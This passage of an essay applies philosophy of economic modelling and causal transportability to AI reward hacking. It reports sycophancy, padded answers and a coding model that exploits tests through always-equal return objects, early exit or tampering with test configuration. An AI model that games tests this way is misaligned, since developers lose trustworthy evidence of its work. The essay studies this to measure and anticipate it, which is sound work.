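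How much the imaginary city adds depends on whether it is credible. Sugden compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but could have. The details can be arbitrary, just as a novelist can make a character 48 years old and from Ipswich. But the assumptions must fit together and fit what people know about causes in the real world. One warning sign is an agent who is perfectly rational in one part of a model and follows crude rules of thumb in another, for no apparent reason.

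By this standard, the running theorem is partly credible. It is easy to believe that a model under pressure to score well will favor the qualities that raise its score, but harder to believe that an agent would learn the users' priorities perfectly, including how much each quality matters, and then act on them only in part.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is more skeptical of reasoning from imaginary cases to real ones. She thinks a model is informative when it isolates a capacity, meaning a stable contribution that a cause makes wherever it operates. Gravity, for example, pulls on a feather as it does on a ball, and physicists know how to combine that pull with air resistance. Cartwright argues that economists have few such principles, so they have to invent much of the structure of their imaginary economies to get any result. Because the result may depend on that invented structure, it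 is risky to expect the same result in an economy with a different one.

Cartwright and Sugden disagree even about Schelling's checkerboard model. Cartwright points to later work in which people always want more integration, and whether they get it depends on the city's layout. Sugden replies that this work replaces Schelling's central assumption, so it doesn't cast doubt on the original result.

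The earlier example of code tests shows why Cartwright's demand matters for AI. In that example, training could make readable programs more common even though the tests ignored readability. Someone who believes that gaps in evaluation always draw effort away from whatever the evaluation misses could reply that this effect was still present but a stronger influence outweighed it. To support that claim, they would have to measure the effect separately and explain how it combines with the other influence. Wang and Huang provide no rule for doing so.

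### Prediction and criticism

Suppose a government estimates the revenue from a sales tax by multiplying the tax by the number of items people buy now. An economist can object that people will probably buy less once the tax raises the price. The objection is useful even if the economist can't say how much less. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, use this example to distinguish prediction from criticism. They had earlier described models as analogies, which people can compare with a real problem much as they would a past case.

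A real situation usually has several plausible models. By their definition, a theory predicts an outcome if all the plausible models lead to it, and it can be used to criticize an argument if the argument holds in only some of them, or in none. In their example, one player offers to split some money, and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Game theory predicts that low offers will succeed if the players care only about money, but not if they also care about pride or fairness. The theory therefore makes no single prediction about the game, but it does show that the first prediction depends on assuming that players care only about money.

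The same distinction applies to the running theorem, which can rebut an argument but can't predict the result of every training method. Suppose a developer argues that a model's answers must have improved in every respect because its reward rose. In the theorem's imaginary world, a policy can gain reward while accuracy falls, and that world is plausible enough to defeat the argument. But a prediction that accuracy will fall would have to hold in every plausible model. The formula for the best policy under RLHF describes another plausible model, in which an unrewarded quality can become more common.

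### Deriving the result again

Economists often derive a result again from a different assumption to try to show that it doesn't depend on an unrealistic one. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) defends the practice by distinguishing three kinds of assumptions. Substantial assumptions describe the cause the modeler cares about. Galilean assumptions remove other causes, as an experimenter might remove the air from a tube. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics possible, and the modeler hopes they have no effect on the result.

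Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in certain regions contains all three kinds of assumption. Its substantial assumptions include transport costs and economies of scale. To keep the mathematics manageable, Krugman also assumed that a fixed share of every shipment is lost in transit, and he used a particular formula for consumers' taste for variety. Other economists later replaced both, and industry in their models still clustered when transport was cheap, economies of scale were large and firms had strong market power.

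Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that this doesn't provide new data about real industry. But it lowers the chance that the result came from the assumption about melting goods. Someone who trusts the assumption about economies of scale more than the one about melting goods therefore has reason to become more confident in the result.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they see as a way of discovering hypotheses rather than confirming them. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, their two main objections are that such results can't specify a causal mechanism and that the models are rarely independent enough of one another. If ten variants share the same false assumption, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, adds a dilemma about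 the new assumption a modeler substitutes to test robustness. If the new assumption is true, the modeler could have relied on it from the start and didn't need robustness analysis. If it is also an idealization, the result still depends on an idealization.

The same exercise can be applied to Wang and Huang's main result by changing two of its assumptions. The table shows the results, using the weights, rewards and $\lambda$ from the worked example, with quality again equal to the square root of effort. One change replaces the fixed budget with a price of 0.5 per unit of effort, so the agent keeps working until more effort isn't worth the price. The other has training add $\lambda r_i$ to each weight and leave the original priorities intact. In the theorem, the evaluation instead replaces part of the weight on the true objective, which lowers the weight on accuracy from 1 to 0.5. The ideal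 effort on accuracy is 1 in all four combinations of these assumptions.

| Effort on accuracy | Evaluation replaces part of the true weights | Evaluation adds to the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 3 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Each unit of effort costs 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Someone who changed only the budget or only the weights would still find the neglect and conclude that the result was robust. Changing both removes it completely. The three models in which accuracy suffers agree because each contains at least one of the two assumptions that can cause the neglect. The number of models that agree is therefore less important than whether they differ in the assumptions that could produce the result.

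Corollary 1(b) also predicts that clarity gains effort, which is false under a fixed budget but true when effort is priced instead. With the theorem's own weights, effort on clarity then rises from 1 to 1.56.

Kuorikoski and colleagues note that a result's lack of robustness may come from a defect in the model or be a clue about the world. Here, the table suggests measuring whether a model does more total work when more is at stake, and whether training weakens priorities it doesn't reward.

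### How the multi-task model has fared with people

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory describes workers, so economists can test it on them. In a laboratory experiment from 2004, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave workers two tasks, only one of which could be part of a contract. Almost all the workers on a piece rate concentrated on the paid task and disregarded the other. Employers could instead offer a voluntary bonus, which they chose after seeing the work on both tasks, so it could reward both. Many paid generous bonuses, and workers put a lot of effort into both tasks.

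Sitzia and Sugden, in *Implementing theoretical models in the laboratory*, examine two experiments in which researchers recreated a model's imaginary situation and put real people in it. In their view, such an experiment tests whether people follow the model's general principles of rational choice, not what the model implies about real shops or investors. A similar limit applies to the experiments that Wang and Huang propose, in which researchers would vary an AI agent's budget, tools and rewards directly. If an agent divides a token budget sensibly among tasks with stated rewards, that shows it can respond to incentives, but not that RLHF made it neglect accuracy.

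Field evidence comes closer to the original question, and the results are mixed. Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka offered bonuses for quantity to 126 workers in Chinese factories, and the effect depended on how the workers were already paid. Those with a flat base wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Those whose base pay was already a piece rate produced slightly more, with no change in quality.

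A 1999 reform in Quebec provides a test in the opposite direction. It let medical specialists switch from full fees for each service to a daily payment plus reduced fees. Etienne Dumont, Bernard Fortin, Nicolas Jacquemet and Bruce Shearer estimated that those who switched provided about 6 percent fewer billable services and spent nearly 4 percent longer on each. They also spent about 8 percent more time on teaching and administration, which the old system hadn't paid for. Doctors chose whether to switch, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for differences between the two groups. Still, the changes are modest and in the direction the theory predicts.

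Other incentive schemes did less harm. Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal studied bonuses that a large American health insurer paid to groups of doctors for performance on certain quality measures. They looked at both rewarded and unrewarded measures and found neither a major improvement in care nor notable disruption. Because the bonuses barely changed the rewarded work, the study is a weak test of whether such incentives harm other work.

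Two randomized trials of teacher pay had different results. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied a program in Kenya that rewarded primary school teachers for their students' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they didn't attend school more often or assign more homework. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses based on mathematics and language scores. After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than students in the comparison schools. They also scored higher in two subjects that the bonuses didn't cover, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies.

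Holmstrom and Milgrom's general theory is consistent with both trials because it allows work on one task to make another easier. For example, a student who reads better will probably learn more science. But the theory can't predict either result until someone knows how the tasks are related. The running theorem makes the stronger claim that, with separate qualities and a fixed budget, every uncovered quality must lose effort. This rules out outcomes like the Indian result.

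These studies make it credible that incentives can divert effort, but they are a poor guide to how much diversion to expect in an AI system. A teacher offered a small bonus is still influenced by professional habits, colleagues and a salary. Training changes the model itself over a huge number of examples, so it could have a much stronger effect. The effect could also be weaker, because a model can sometimes write a longer answer easily, while a teacher's time is limited.

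### What would justify extending the theorem

Each position sets a different requirement for applying the theorem to a new training method.

| Position | Grounds for extending the theorem | How the theorem does now |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Accurate predictions for similar methods, and a description of where they hold | Wang and Huang report no tests, and their stated limits exclude almost nothing |
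| Gibbard and Varian | Assumptions close enough to the truth for the new method, or the same result from very different caricatures | The result survives some changes in the assumptions, but not all |
| Sugden | A credible imaginary case that resembles the new method, along with similar real cases | The pull of rewarded qualities is credible, but perfect priorities elsewhere are not |
| Cartwright | A stable contribution from gaps in evaluation, and a rule for combining it with other causes | There is no such rule |
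| Gilboa and colleagues | The same result in every plausible model of the new method | Plausible models disagree, so the theorem works only as a criticism |

In practice, the disagreement is mainly about which evidence to collect. Suppose researchers train ten models with RLHF and find that all ten neglect accuracy when the reward omits it. A developer now plans to train on automatically checked answers instead. Friedman would count the ten results as evidence for the theorem, with a weight that depends on how similar the two methods are. Sugden would treat them much like ten American cities someone has seen before visiting an eleventh. For both, the natural next step is to train a few models with the new method and check whether they also neglect accuracy when the reward omits it.

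Gibbard and Varian would ask why the theorem worked for the first ten models. If those models had a strict length limit and the new ones don't, the earlier success may be irrelevant. Cartwright would also ask whether the pull away from accuracy stays the same when other parts of the training change. All three would therefore put more effort into measuring the length limit, the models' internal priorities and the effects of both than into adding an eleventh model trained the same way.

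The developer has good reason to measure accuracy separately without waiting for this dispute to end. By the standard of Gilboa and colleagues, the theorem already shows that a rising reward is not enough evidence that accuracy has improved. But the theorem is not sufficient reason to follow Wang and Huang's procedure, which ranks qualities by risk and uses the ranking to decide which ones to monitor, because the ranking relies on assumptions still in dispute.

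## Stating what must stay the same for a finding to transfer

A developer who has seen ten RLHF models neglect accuracy, and now plans to use another method, has a question about external validity. Most writing on external validity lists threats, or reasons a finding might not hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead look for the assumptions that would justify applying a result from a source to a target. Sugden's traveler judges that similar forces are at work in another city. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability makes that judgment explicit for each mechanism separately.

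The procedure is to draw a causal diagram, mark every place where the source and target may differ, and check whether you can block every path from those differences to the outcome. If you can, the diagram yields a transport formula that combines experimental results from the source with measurements from the target.

### Drawing the causes and marking the differences

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable also has a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. One can draw the graph without knowing these rules.

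An intervention, written $do(x)$, replaces the rule for one variable, $X$, with a fixed value $x$ and leaves the other rules unchanged. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the chance of outcome $y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$ for everyone, as a randomized trial does for one group. It can differ from $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of $y$ among those who already have $x$ without anyone setting it. For example, if older people seek a treatment more often and also recover more slowly, the people who take it may recover more slowly than others even if the treatment works.

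To compare a source and a target setting, you draw a selection diagram by taking a causal graph they share and adding a selection node that points to each variable whose rule or background factors may differ between them. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, describe the diagram as a "carrier of invariance claims", because each missing selection node is a claim that a mechanism is the same in both settings. Someone who knew nothing about the target would have to put a selection node on every variable, which would make the source experiment useless.

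Next, you delete all arrows into $X$, because an experimenter who sets $X$ overrides its usual causes. Then you look for open paths from the selection nodes to the outcome. Comparing only cases with the same value of a variable usually closes a path that runs through it. But if two arrows on the path point into that variable, the path starts out closed and the comparison opens it. For example, two coin tosses are unrelated, but among pairs with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other.

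If no path is open to begin with, the effect is directly transportable, meaning that it is the same in both settings. If you can close every path by comparing cases with the same values of some measured variables $Z$, those variables form an S-admissible set. When the treatment doesn't affect $Z$, the transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where the asterisk marks the target. You take the experimental result for each value of $Z$ from the source and average these results according to how common each value is in the target.

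### One set of numbers, three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where only observation is possible. They give no figures, so suppose that in the trial, 60 percent of treated people with some characteristic $Z$ recover, compared with 30 percent of those without it. In Los Angeles, 40 percent of treated people have $Z$, so 42 percent recover overall. In New York, 50 percent of all residents have $Z$, as do 70 percent of those who already choose to take the treatment.

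The right prediction for New York depends on what $Z$ is.

| What $Z$ is | How the cities differ | Share with $Z$ to use | Predicted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | New York has more older people | 50% | 45% |
| Language skill, a proxy for age | New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier | None; no reweighting | 42% |
| A biological marker that the treatment can produce | The treatment produces it more often in New York | 70% | 51% |

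In the age case, a selection node points to age, and age affects recovery. No selection node points to recovery, so people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. Age is therefore S-admissible, and the reweighting formula applies. The 70 percent figure is irrelevant because it only reflects older people's greater tendency to seek treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim show that you can always ignore a selection node that points only to the treatment, since randomization removes differences in who takes it.

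Language skill doesn't affect recovery. It predicts recovery in the trial only because it is correlated with age, which neither study measured. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. Reweighting by skill would introduce an error, because a New Yorker with a given level of skill is probably younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level.

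If the cities did differ in age, the unadjusted result would be wrong too. No amount of data on treatment, skill and recovery could show which situation holds because, as Pearl and Bareinboim point out, the age graph can produce any data that the language-skill graph can. Researchers have to choose the formula based on what they know about the causes.

The marker lies on the path from treatment to recovery, so its frequency depends on the treatment. The derivation takes two steps:

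$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x)$$

The first step averages recovery over the marker levels we would see if everyone received the treatment. The second step replaces both terms with known quantities. Recovery at each level of the marker is the same in both cities because the only selection node points to the marker. If no unmeasured factor influences both who takes the treatment and who has the marker, then 70 percent of people would have the marker if everyone received the treatment, the same share as among those who chose it.

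More complicated diagrams can need several such steps. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm finds a formula for any selection diagram that has one and otherwise shows that none exists.

### What happens when people act on a marker

Pearl and Bareinboim connect the marker case to surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for a slow or expensive outcome. If cholesterol predicts heart disease in a long trial, for instance, manufacturers will rush to sell products that lower cholesterol. The population in which cholesterol was a good predictor then no longer exists, and researchers have to work out the drug's effect again.

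Their formula handles this if the only change is in how the marker responds to the drug, and if no hidden factor affects both the marker and the outcome. The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose a good diet gives people the marker and helps them recover, but the marker itself has no effect on recovery. Half of the treated people eat well, and 60 percent of them recover, compared with 30 percent of the others. Only the people who eat well have the marker, so 60 percent of people with the marker recover. If a company then sells a supplement that gives everyone the marker, only 45 percent of people with the marker will recover, but the formula would still predict 60 percent.

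Nothing about recovery has changed, and the selection node still points only to the marker. But the marker isn't S-admissible. Diet and the supplement both affect it, so comparing people with the same marker level opens a path from the supplement through diet to recovery.

Optimizing a proxy reward creates much the same problem. A starting model's longer answers might be more accurate because careful work produces both length and accuracy. A reward model that learns to score length will then predict accuracy well. Once reinforcement learning rewards length, however, the model being trained can pad its answers, and the score predicts accuracy much less well. The eventual fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score is consistent with this.

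Reinforcement learning probably undermines a surrogate more than the supplement company does. The company changes the marker in one way, while training also steers the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Training against the reward model therefore creates a different target, and the reward model's accuracy on existing answers is a finding about the source.

### A selection diagram for reward hacking

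To apply the method to alignment, let the treatment be training pressure, meaning how strongly training optimizes the model against its evaluation. The outcome is whether the model hacks the reward on a given task, as measured by a gold reward. The covariate is task coverage, meaning whether the evaluation rewards every quality that matters for the task. Training pressure and coverage both have arrows to hacking. A selection node points to coverage because the source and target contain different mixtures of tasks.

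In an invented example, an experiment in the source finds that, after heavy training, a model hacks on 5 percent of covered tasks and 40 percent of uncovered ones. Uncovered tasks make up 20 percent of tasks in the source and 70 percent in the target.

| Setting | Hacking on covered tasks | Hacking on uncovered tasks | Share uncovered | Overall hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 5% | 40% | 20% | 12% |
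| Target | 5% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 70% | 29.5% |

The overall rate more than doubles even though the model behaves exactly as before on each kind of task. A developer who compared only the overall rates could easily attribute the increase to the target's training method, when it comes entirely from the target's tasks.

These are rates after heavy training. The effect of training is each rate minus the rate the same calculation gives without training pressure. If the starting model hacks on 2 percent of tasks of either kind, training adds 10 percentage points in the source and 27.5 in the target.

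The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change which tasks the model receives. Users might respond to a more impressive model by giving it harder work that is more difficult to evaluate. Coverage would then resemble the biological marker, and the developer would need to use the share of uncovered tasks after training. If that share rose from 50 to 70 percent, using the old figure would give a hacking rate of 22.5 percent instead of the correct 29.5 percent.

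If the target may also differ in how training pressure leads to hacking, the diagram needs a selection node on hacking itself. This node points directly to the outcome, so there is no intermediate variable that could block the path. The developer knows the source rates and that 70 percent of the target's tasks are uncovered, but those facts are compatible with very different targets.

| Possible target | Hacking on covered tasks | Hacking on uncovered tasks | Overall hacking |
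|---|---|---|---|
| Less prone to hacking | 1% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Same as the source | 5% | 40% | 29.5% |
| More prone to hacking | 10% | 80% | 59% |

The same approach can prove that a transfer is impossible. If two models match on all the available data but give different answers, no formula can compute the answer from those data.

The developer could still measure hacking in the target. If models there had received different amounts of training for reasons unrelated to hacking, comparing them directly would reveal how training affects hacking, and the source experiment would be unnecessary. But developers may stop training when they notice hacking. The most heavily trained models would then be those least prone to it, and the comparison would make training look safer than it is.

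### Is a new training method a new population or a different treatment?

The diagram can represent a switch from RLHF to DPO in two ways. The first treats the training method as part of the setting, so the source is RLHF models, the target is DPO models, and the treatment in both is training pressure. The developer must then assume that a given amount of pressure is the same intervention under either method.

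That claim is hard to defend. Gao et al. and Rafailov et al. both plotted gold scores against distance from the starting model, which gives a common scale. But this distance is partly a result of training, so setting it to the same value doesn't mean doing the same thing to the model. RLHF and DPO can also go wrong for different reasons, so the diagram needs a selection node on hacking unless someone has evidence that hacking rates match under the two methods.

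A selection node that points only to the treatment doesn't prevent a finding from transferring, but this rule is for settings that differ in how likely people are to take the same drug. It doesn't cover two different drugs with the same name, so it doesn't justify putting the selection node on training pressure instead.

The alternative is to make the training method the treatment, with RLHF and DPO as two of its possible values. An experiment that used only RLHF then estimates $P(y \mid do(\text{RLHF}))$. Reweighting can't turn this into $P(y \mid do(\text{DPO}))$, just as it can't turn a trial of aspirin into a trial of ibuprofen. Someone has to train models with DPO, but they could compare the two methods on the source's tasks and then reweight the DPO results for the target's coverage.

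Pearl and Bareinboim mention related work by Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele on predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another. For training methods, such a prediction could rely on intermediate quantities. Wang and Huang's theorem implies a diagram of this kind, in which the method affects hacking only through the effort budget, the reward weights and $\lambda$. Call these three quantities $m$. If no hidden factor affects both $m$ and hacking, then

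$$P(y \mid do(\text{DPO})) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(m))\, P(m \mid do(\text{DPO}))$$

A researcher could vary $m$ in RLHF experiments, measure it in DPO models and predict how often those models will hack. However, the formula fails if DPO affects hacking other than through $m$. In an earlier example, DPO could produce a model that mostly wrote an answer that appeared in none of the comparisons. That behavior came from a gap in the data and followed neither the evaluation nor the true objective, so a weighted mixture of the two can't describe it.

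### Can the size of an effect transfer when other causes differ?

A selection node on the outcome stops a transfer even if the difference has nothing to do with the treatment. The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt objects to this in a blog post, *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019). Suppose a trial in men finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. To extend this result to women with a selection diagram, researchers would have to measure every cause of heart disease that differs between men and women. A doctor would more naturally assume that the size of the effect, zero, is the same in women.

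*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2016) describes two things that could stay the same. One is the distribution of outcomes with and without treatment, which Pearl and Bareinboim try to transfer. The other is the size of the effect. To transfer it, researchers need to account only for the factors that change how strongly people respond.

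The size of an effect depends on the scale used to measure it, though. Huitfeldt's post illustrates this with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette in Russia, where 1 percent of people die within a year if they don't play and 18 percent die if they do. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5 percent die each year.

| Scale | Effect in Russia | Predicted deaths in Norway if everyone plays |
|---|---|---|
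| Ratio of the risks of death | 18 | 9% |
| Ratio of the odds of death | 21.7 | 9.8% |
| Ratio of the chances of survival | About 5/6 | 17.1% |
| Difference in risk | 17 points | 17.5% |

The survival ratio gives the right answer because it reflects the physical fact that five of the revolver's six chambers are empty. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) derives three conditions for this ratio to stay the same across settings when a treatment raises a risk. The treatment must not prevent the outcome in anyone, people susceptible to it must be equally common in both settings, and susceptibility must be unrelated to the other causes of the outcome.

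Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, accept this kind of prediction but argue that a more detailed selection diagram can justify it. In their version, Russian roulette raises the death rate in Los Angeles from 1 to 17.5 percent, and New York's usual death rate is 5 percent. A diagram with only roulette and death has a selection node on death, which rules out a transfer. The more detailed diagram separates two causes of death, poor health and bad luck with the revolver. These causes are independent, and only health has a selection node.

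This still isn't enough, because nobody has measured health. Cinelli and Pearl add that a person dies if poor health kills them or if they play and have bad luck. Anyone who would have survived without playing therefore faces the same risk from the revolver in either city. That risk is $(17.5 - 1)/99$, or one in six. In New York, 5 percent die anyway and a sixth of the other 95 percent die from playing, for a total of 20.8 percent.

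The two sides therefore agree on the calculation, and Huitfeldt is right that a plain selection diagram misses it. Cinelli and Pearl's approach has the advantage of writing out the mechanism, which shows when the calculation will fail. They used a trial of vitamin A in the Indonesian province of Aceh to predict children's survival with supplements in West Java, where survival without supplements was lower. They predicted 96.7 percent survival, and the actual figure was 96.8 percent. But their model assumes that the children who died had diseases that vitamin A could affect. If many died of other causes, the part of the effect that was supposed to stay the same may differ between Aceh and West Java.

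For reward hacking, the choice of scale could greatly change the predicted rate. Suppose training raises hacking from 2 to 12 percent of tasks in the source, and the starting model in the target already hacks on 10 percent. After training, the target rate would be 60 percent if the risk ratio stays the same, and 19.2 percent if the survival ratio does. Using the survival ratio is correct only if training never stops a model from hacking a task it would otherwise have hacked. That is doubtful, since feedback sometimes penalizes an exploit. Without this assumption, Cinelli and Pearl's method gives a range of 11 to 19.2 percent.

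Even that range assumes that training changes the same share of hacked and unhacked tasks in both settings. Tasks with weak checks may be vulnerable both to the starting model's exploits and to the ones it learns in training. If so, a target with more such tasks could fall outside the range.

Experiments in two or more sources can test this assumption. In Cinelli and Pearl's example, 10 percent of those who don't play in a second roulette trial in Chicago die, compared with 25 percent of those who do. Together, the two trials imply that roulette kills a sixth of those who would otherwise live and saves nobody. If only 5 percent of the people in Chicago had died without playing, the same equations would have given a negative probability, so the assumption would be wrong.

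### How large would an unmeasured difference have to be?

A developer may suspect that source and target differ in some unmeasured factor without knowing how much it matters. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) shows that the resulting error in a transferred effect is how strongly the factor changes the effect of the treatment, multiplied by how much the factor's average level differs between the settings after adjusting for the measured factors. If the first is at most $\Gamma$ and the second at most $\Lambda$, the true effect lies within $\Gamma\Lambda$ of the estimate.

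In the hacking example, coverage accounts for the whole difference in effect between the source and the target. Training increases hacking by 35 percentage points more on uncovered tasks than on covered ones, and the share of uncovered tasks is 50 percentage points higher in the target. Multiplying the two gives 17.5 points, which is the difference between the effect in the source (10 points) and in the target (27.5 points).

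Suppose nobody recorded whether the model could see the code that checks its work. If seeing the code changes the effect of training by at most 20 points, and the share of tasks where the model can see it differs by at most 30 points between the study and the target, the error is at most 6 points, so the effect in the target is between 21.5 and 33.5 points. An unmeasured factor would have to matter about 1.6 times as much as coverage to reduce the effect to zero. A developer who considers coverage the most important factor might find this unlikely.

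Asiaee and colleagues recommend a similar comparison with measured factors, but express strength as a share of the remaining variation so that factors on different scales can be compared. Their results assume that the effect changes linearly with the unmeasured factor, and the range depends on guesses about that factor's strength. In one of their simulations, the range never contained the true effect when $\Gamma$ was too small.

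This kind of analysis suits a change of tasks or users better than a change of method, because it assumes the treatment is the same in both settings. If DPO and RLHF are different treatments, a wider range for RLHF's effect is still not a range for DPO's effect.

### Measured effects, theorems and outside support

Transport formulas need an effect measured in a source, such as the rates of 5 and 40 percent. A theorem provides no measured effect to reweight, so a developer can only check whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the target.

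A theorem could also help by giving a reason to leave out a selection node. Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 is too weak to do this for hacking. The earlier comparison of two values of $\lambda$ showed that two methods can both satisfy the proposition's assumptions and still neglect uncovered qualities to very different degrees, so one method's hacking rates may be a poor guide to the other's.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that deciding where two settings may differ takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one of them. In the hacking diagram, the main thing to establish is that the rates on covered and uncovered tasks are each the same in the target as in the source. Neither the source experiment nor a count of the target's tasks can show this.

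Studies of several training methods could provide some support, as long as they report the rates for covered and uncovered tasks separately. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) complains that researchers who combine studies usually just take weighted averages, "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Suppose three methods all lead to hacking on 5 percent of covered tasks and 40 percent of uncovered ones, but the studies use task sets that are 20, 40 and 70 percent uncovered. Their overall rates will be 12, 19 and 29.5 percent, and the average of about 20 percent is no use for predicting a fourth method's rate on a different set of tasks. The separate rates would be the same for all three methods, which is a reason to expect similar rates from the fourth, especially if it resembles the others.

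## Choosing observations that would confirm or refute the claim

Suppose experiments found that three training methods each led to hacking on 40 percent of the tasks that the evaluation didn't cover. That would fit Wang and Huang's theorem, but it would also fit explanations that have little to do with gaps in evaluation. To support the theorem over those explanations, researchers need an observation that the theorem predicts and they don't.

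In the worked example, a model writes thorough answers that contain too many errors. One rival explanation is that the model lacks the ability to get the facts right. Another is that the evaluation rewards thoroughness so heavily that accuracy suffers. Reducing that reward would then solve the problem even if nothing rewarded accuracy. A third is that the model learned a spurious pattern, for instance because the preferred answers in its training data happened to be both long and careless.

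### Flattery and long answers

Wang and Huang say their theory matches two known failures, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needlessly long answers. This is weak support because the rival explanations can account for both failures too. For example, a model may agree with a mistaken user because it fails to detect the error, because raters reward agreement too much, or because agreement often follows a confident statement in its training text.

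The value of an observation depends on how much more likely it is under the theorem than under a rival explanation. Suppose long answers are 95 percent likely if the theorem is right and 90 percent likely if the rival is. Seeing them multiplies the odds in the theorem's favor by only about 1.06. An observation that is 80 percent likely under the theorem and 10 percent likely under the rival multiplies those odds by 8.

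The two examples also don't test the theorem's main claim, which is about qualities the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang attribute both to an evaluation that gives too much weight to something it does reward.

### Rewarding accuracy and watching the other qualities

A better test is to start rewarding the neglected quality and see what happens to the others. In the worked example, the evaluation rewards thoroughness at 4, clarity at 1.5 and accuracy not at all. If it also rewards accuracy at 1.5, the effective weight on accuracy rises from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.25$. The effort spent on each quality is still proportional to the square of its effective weight, and the budget is still 3.

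| Quality | Effective weight before | Effective weight after | Effort before | Effort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Clarity | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Accuracy gets more than five times as much effort. Thoroughness and clarity each get 14 percent less, although their rewards haven't changed, because accuracy now takes more of the shared budget.

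If the model makes factual errors because it lacks ability, we should not expect this loss. Rewarding accuracy either won't help or will teach the model to get the facts right, and neither gives a reason for thoroughness or clarity to decline. If accuracy improves while thoroughness and clarity hold steady, that would therefore count against the theorem.

This observation would count as evidence only if the token budget stayed fixed. A budget 16 percent larger would exactly offset the loss, so researchers need to hold the token limit constant and check that the model's answers reach it. The loss is also smaller in quality scores than in effort. If scores grow with the square root of effort, the thoroughness and clarity scores fall by 7 percent, while the accuracy score more than doubles.

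The loss is evidence for a fixed budget, but not for everything else in the theorem. When effort carries a per-unit penalty instead of a fixed budget, as in the earlier robustness check, rewarding accuracy doesn't reduce the other qualities. When the budget is fixed but the evaluation adds to the model's original priorities without weakening them, the other two qualities still lose about 14 percent. The experiment therefore can't show whether training weakened the priority the model originally gave to accuracy.

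It also can't rule out wrongly weighted rewards, because raising a reward that was merely too low would shift effort in the same direction. A second change separates the two explanations. Researchers could leave accuracy unrewarded but reduce the rewards for thoroughness and clarity to 1 each, which matches their true weights. The theorem predicts efforts of 1.33 on thoroughness, 1.33 on clarity and 0.33 on accuracy, so accuracy would recover somewhat but still get only a third of the effort it should. If the only problem was that thoroughness was rewarded too heavily, accuracy should recover completely.

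To test for a spurious pattern, researchers can rebalance the data without changing the rewards, so that long answers are no longer more careless than short ones. The theorem predicts that accuracy will stay low. The coverage experiment can also help. As the example of readable programs showed, optimizing a score can make an unrewarded quality more common if the starting model's high-scoring answers tend to have it. If the starting model's more accurate answers are also more thorough, this account predicts that rewarding accuracy will increase thoroughness, while the theorem predicts a decrease.

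An increase wouldn't necessarily refute Wang and Huang's claim, because they accept that the same work can improve two qualities at once. They would need to say in advance which qualities they consider separate.

### What happens when the evaluator changes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a similar experiment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with tests it could exploit in three ways: returning an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, ending the program early, or tampering with the test configuration. About 180 steps into training, when the model was hacking the tests in 40 percent of attempts, they copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward.

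Three of the copies had two of the weaknesses closed and one left open. Hacking moved to the open weakness, which accounted for 85 to 91 percent of each copy's hacks. Another copy received the gold reward, a complete set of tests. Its hacking rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps, and fully correct solutions became more common.

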